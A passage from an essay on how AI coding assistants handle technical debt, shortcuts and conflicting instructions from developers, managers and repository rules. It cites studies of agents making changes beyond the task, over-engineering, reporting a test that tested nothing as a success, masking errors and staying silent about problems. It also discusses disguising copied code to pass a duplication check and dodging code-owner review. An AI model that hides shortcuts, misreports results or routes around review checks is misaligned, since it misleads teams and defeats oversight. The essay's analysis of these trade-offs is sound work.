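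However, a habit of adding needless structure would spread just as widely as a habit of copying. Scale therefore does not show which habit is better, but it is a reason for AI companies to test their models' habits carefully, because one correction can reach every user.

### The case for doing what the requester asked

A developer who asks for speed has the authority to direct the work, and usually knows more than the assistant about the deadline. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that agents should identify where trade-offs arise in a task and let the user choose. They write that users now often get only a finished result to accept or reject. The best argument for resisting the request is that the developer's authority over the task does not include her colleagues' time next year. Her manager may have that authority, but the assistant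 usually can't tell whether he has agreed. If the assistant explains the trade-off and then follows her choice, it respects her authority and gives her an explanation she can pass on to her manager.

Some debt is also prudent, as Cunningham accepted from the start. An assistant that objected to every shortcut would be wrong whenever releasing sooner was worth the extra work later. But Cunningham approved of debt only if it was repaid promptly, and a team is more likely to repay a debt that somebody has recorded.

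Assistants may also predict future needs badly. When Waseem and colleagues gave an assistant only a general description of a program, it often suggested "fancy" features beyond their requirements. Designing for changes that never come wastes the requester's evening and leaves more code to maintain. This objection is weaker when the need already exists. The web shop will have two payment methods tomorrow, and both must charge the right tax, so the calculation belongs in one place whether or not a third method is ever added.

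Even when the need is real, the assistant may build too much. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose model has standing instructions to keep code simple. The paper explains that language models tend to add unnecessary abstractions, helper classes and levels of indirection, which make code harder to debug and maintain. Wang and colleagues had two language models examine agents' successful fixes for real bugs where those fixes were longer than the human ones. The models found changes beyond the task in 50 to 65 per cent of these fixes, and over-engineering in about 10 per cent. These shares may be too high, because the researchers told the models to assume that the human fix was minimal and optimal.

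*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when to stop improving code. A simulated user asked Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them, to refactor each of 60 already fairly clean Java programs ten times in a row, without ever saying what to improve. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 smaller programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 classes, methods and similar parts to each program and deleted about seven.

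Nearly all the improvement in complexity, code smells and estimated technical debt came in the first turn. After that, the agents kept adding code and making its parts more dependent on each other. The researchers simulated a very demanding user, so the experiment shows how agents respond to repeated requests, not how much they refactor without being asked. It supports making one limited improvement with a clear purpose, and is a reason to be wary of a general instruction to make code better.

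It also suggests that refusals do not last. On the smaller programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average, earlier than any other model. But when the user kept asking, it changed, on average, nearly seven times as many lines as the original program contained. A requester whose assistant declines to make the payment copy might still get it by asking again.

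### Disposable and durable code

Much of the code that people request will never need maintenance. In *Disposable Code Is Here to Stay* (June 2025), the engineer Charity Majors distinguished disposable code from durable code. People generate, use and throw away disposable code, such as experiments, design mock-ups and scripts that process one set of data. Durable code runs systems such as bank transactions and flight paths, where failures have serious consequences and people have to understand the system. The distinction depends on how much maintenance people expect to do, not on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Majors saw no point in making software more reliable than it needs to be.

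Within a year, Majors (2026) wrote in *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code* that half of what she had written was no longer true. She now drew on the engineer Chad Fowler (not the Martin Fowler who classified technical debt). He argues that when rewriting code takes little effort, replacing it is safer than editing it. Code then becomes a temporary copy of what the team knows about the system, and the team can discard it when it is out of date.

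In a 2026 essay on her blog, charity.wtf, whose title Willison (2026) gives as *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors quotes a test in which a team imagines deleting its whole program. If the team can't bear to lose it, that is usually because nobody has written down what the program must do, which failures are unacceptable or how to check a new version. In *Disposable software* (Seth's Blog, 2026), the marketing writer Seth Godin makes the less technical case that new software is often easier to write than old software is to maintain.

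If Fowler is right, developers should worry less about duplicated routines and more about unwritten requirements. Suppose the developer left one check out of the payment copy because banks already perform it. If this is recorded only in the code, an agent that regenerates the routine could put the check back or remove it from the card payments as well. The team would fail Fowler's test whether or not the code contained duplicates. An assistant that followed his view would spend its extra minutes on a test or a note about the missing check rather than on a more elegant structure.

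Majors herself says the tools for safely regenerating code this way do not exist yet. She still thinks anything of value depends on durability, and gives financial transactions as an example. (Her company, Honeycomb, sells tools for observing live software, which would matter more if teams replaced code often.) Some developers already behave as if regeneration worked. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who could not understand their AI-generated code, so they gave its bugs back to an AI and relied on tests to check the repairs. The researchers conclude that this bypassed the debt without removing it and made the teams more dependent on AI.

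Majors notes that a product may begin as a disposable prototype and become durable later. An assistant has some clues about whether code is disposable, such as whether it is in a scratch folder or handles live payments, and whether other parts of the program call it. The requester can settle the question by saying she will delete the code tomorrow, though she may turn out to be wrong.

### Three cases with numbers

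The right response depends on the situation. Under the rule from the payment example, a shortcut is a net benefit to everyone combined if *s* > *pnd*, and to the requester if *s* > *qpnd*. All the values below are invented.

| | Solo throwaway script | Team's release (the payment copy) | Contractor who will leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved now (*s*) | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Probability that the code survives (*p*) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
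| Later changes (*n*) | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Extra hours per change (*d*) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Requester's share of changes (*q*) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected interest in hours (*pnd*) | 0.125 | 12 | 27 |
| Requester's net hours | 0.875 gained | 3 gained | 10 gained |
| Everyone's net hours | 0.875 gained | 6 lost | 17 lost |

A man working alone wants a script to convert one spreadsheet of addresses. The expected interest is under eight minutes, so the assistant should write the quick version and say nothing about maintainability. The uncertain number is *p*, because scripts like this sometimes become permanent. Even if this one were certain to survive, he would lose only a quarter of an hour overall, and the loss would be his own. If it survived and needed twenty changes instead of five, the interest would be five hours. The assistant doesn't need to predict this, because if he comes back for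 a third change, the script is evidently not disposable and the assistant can suggest an hour of tidying. Waiting until then loses him half an hour on the first two changes.

**The team's release.** The group loses six hours to the payment copy if nobody does anything about it. By the earlier estimates, a one-minute comment that points to the other routine reduces the loss to two hours, and merging the routines the next week, which is also easy, reduces it to one. Once the comment is there, merging saves only one more hour on average.

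The number of later changes is hard to know in advance. Without a comment, the copy would save the group three hours if there were five changes, but lose the group eighteen hours if there were forty. Either way, the comment is worth the minute it takes to write. Setting a date for the merger is more useful if many changes are likely, and the team can decide on one after the release, when it knows more.

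Asking for confirmation makes sense only if the developer is there to answer. If the agent is working overnight, it should write the copy she asked for and report the trade-off in its final message. The trade-off also changes if an assistant makes the careful version much faster to write. If the shared routine took three hours and the copy took one, as in the earlier example of faster coding, she could build and test the shared routine that evening, and the assistant should tell her so before it starts.

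A contractor in his last week has to add a reporting feature to a client's program for a fixed price. He won't make any of the later changes, so he gains from every shortcut, however much work it causes. The client loses 27 hours. Suppose an intermediate version takes three hours longer than the quickest one and reduces the extra work per change to a quarter of an hour. The client's extra work then falls to 6.75 hours, slightly less than the seven hours this version still saves. Of the three cases, this one gives the assistant the strongest reason to propose better code than it was asked for. If the contractor still wants the quickest version, the assistant can write it but should record the debt in the handover notes, where the client will see it.

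The client probably knows best whether the feature will survive. If *p* were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the interest would be nine hours and even the quickest version would save time overall, so the assistant can suggest that the contractor ask the client. The extra time each later change takes, *d*, is harder to find out. The quickest version saves time overall if *d* is less than about 22 minutes, which is possible if agents do the maintenance.

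*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared how agents did on later tasks when they started from human developers' code and when they started from their own earlier code. It used 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did worse when building on their own work, but this was because their earlier changes had broken tests, not because the code was harder to maintain. Trivedi and Schmitt found that agents working in cleaner code returned about a third less often to files they had already edited. Neither study tested deliberate shortcuts, but together they suggest that *d* may be small for an agent if the contractor hands over code that passes all its tests.

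A more carefully designed program does not always have a lower *d* for people either. Northeastern PRL's *Disappearing Code* (2018) describes maintainers who discarded a large program written in a typed functional language, a kind many programmers do not know, and replaced it with a script. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why an assistant should consider who will inherit the code, since an elaborate design that suits the contractor may be useless to the client's staff.

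### Accepting a shortcut openly and hiding one

In the payment example, leaving the copy unmarked saves the requester about a minute but adds four of the twelve expected hours of extra maintenance work.

A shortcut is open if the people who approve and inherit the code can easily find out about it. For example, if an assistant copies a shared routine instead of extending it, the shortcut is open when the developer knows she is getting a copy, the pull request describes it as one, and the code points to the original. The assistant hides the shortcut if it reports that it extended the routine. It can also hide a shortcut less directly, such as by masking an error so that a feature appears to work. Harding told LeadDev that AI strongly tends to produce code that nobody will label a defect. If so, an assistant may hide shortcuts without anyone asking it to.

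Sometimes a developer asks the agent to hide the debt. Suppose the team's duplication check blocks copied code, and the developer tells the agent to rename variables until the check passes. The agent can still write the copy, but it should decline to disguise it, because the disguise's only purpose is to mislead the team. The developer then has to spend a few minutes asking someone for an exception, or miss the release if nobody is available. That can be a serious setback, but the team chose to risk it when it decided that the check should block changes.

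The arguments about authority and prudent debt do not justify hiding a shortcut. If a shortcut is hidden, a manager can't exercise his authority over it and the team can't plan to fix it. Hiding it isn't harmless just because the requester tells the assistant her real reasons, since the people she is misleading are not in the conversation.

### "Do not mention quality again"

Suppose the developer has read two warnings about the copy and types "do not mention quality again". She already knows the downside, so a third warning would only delay her. The assistant should stop advising her about maintainability, even indirectly by asking pointedly whether she is sure.

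The instruction doesn't make clear which comments the assistant may put in the code. Calling the routine a "quick hack" would judge its quality, which she has asked the assistant not to do. But the assistant can reasonably add a comment such as "tax rules also apply in the card routine", because the next programmer needs that information to change the code correctly, and she will see the comment when she looks at the changes. If she deletes it or asks for code without comments, the assistant should accept that, because she is entitled to decide what goes into her code. It should still describe the change accurately in the commit message, and tell the truth if she or a reviewer asks whether the code duplicates anything.

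Her instruction doesn't cover defects. If the agent discovers that the copy charges the wrong tax, it has to tell her, because customers will pay the wrong amount tomorrow. An assistant could read the instruction too broadly and keep quiet about defects too. The models that Wu and colleagues tested sometimes kept quiet about problems even without such an instruction.

It is less clear what the assistant should do if she requests a third copy next month. This is a new decision with its own consequences, and she may have forgotten the earlier warning. But she said "again" without setting a time limit, so the assistant should respect her instruction if it still has it. It can add the third routine to the factual comment so that the team can find all three.

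### A manager's instruction against the repository's rules

In the other hard case, the manager himself tells the agent to copy the card routine and finish by tonight, but the repository's instruction file requires all payment methods to go through the shared routine. Maintainers wrote that rule to prevent this kind of copying.

The agent should first check that the rule is still current. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave agents bugs to fix in projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but some also followed the outdated line. They searched a folder that no longer existed, or ran a test command that tested nothing, which one agent reported as a success. Whether the maintainer heard about the problem depended on when the agent found it. If the shop has replaced its shared routine, the rule no longer applies, and the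 agent should report that the file needs correcting.

If the rule is current, a manager who is responsible for the product can normally make an exception for one release. The agent should tell him that the copy breaks a written rule, since he may not know the rule exists. If he confirms, the agent can write the copy and state in the pull request that he approved an exception. It should leave the rule in the file, because he asked only for an exception and the next agent should still follow the rule.

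Some rules require approval from particular people. If the payment code has designated owners who must approve every change, the manager's message to the agent does not replace their approval. The agent can prepare the copy, explain the deadline in the pull request and ask the owners for a quick review. It should not avoid that review by moving the copy to a folder that has no owners. If the owners are asleep and the release cannot wait, someone with permission to override the requirement can do so under their own name, and the owners will find the exception in the record the next morning.
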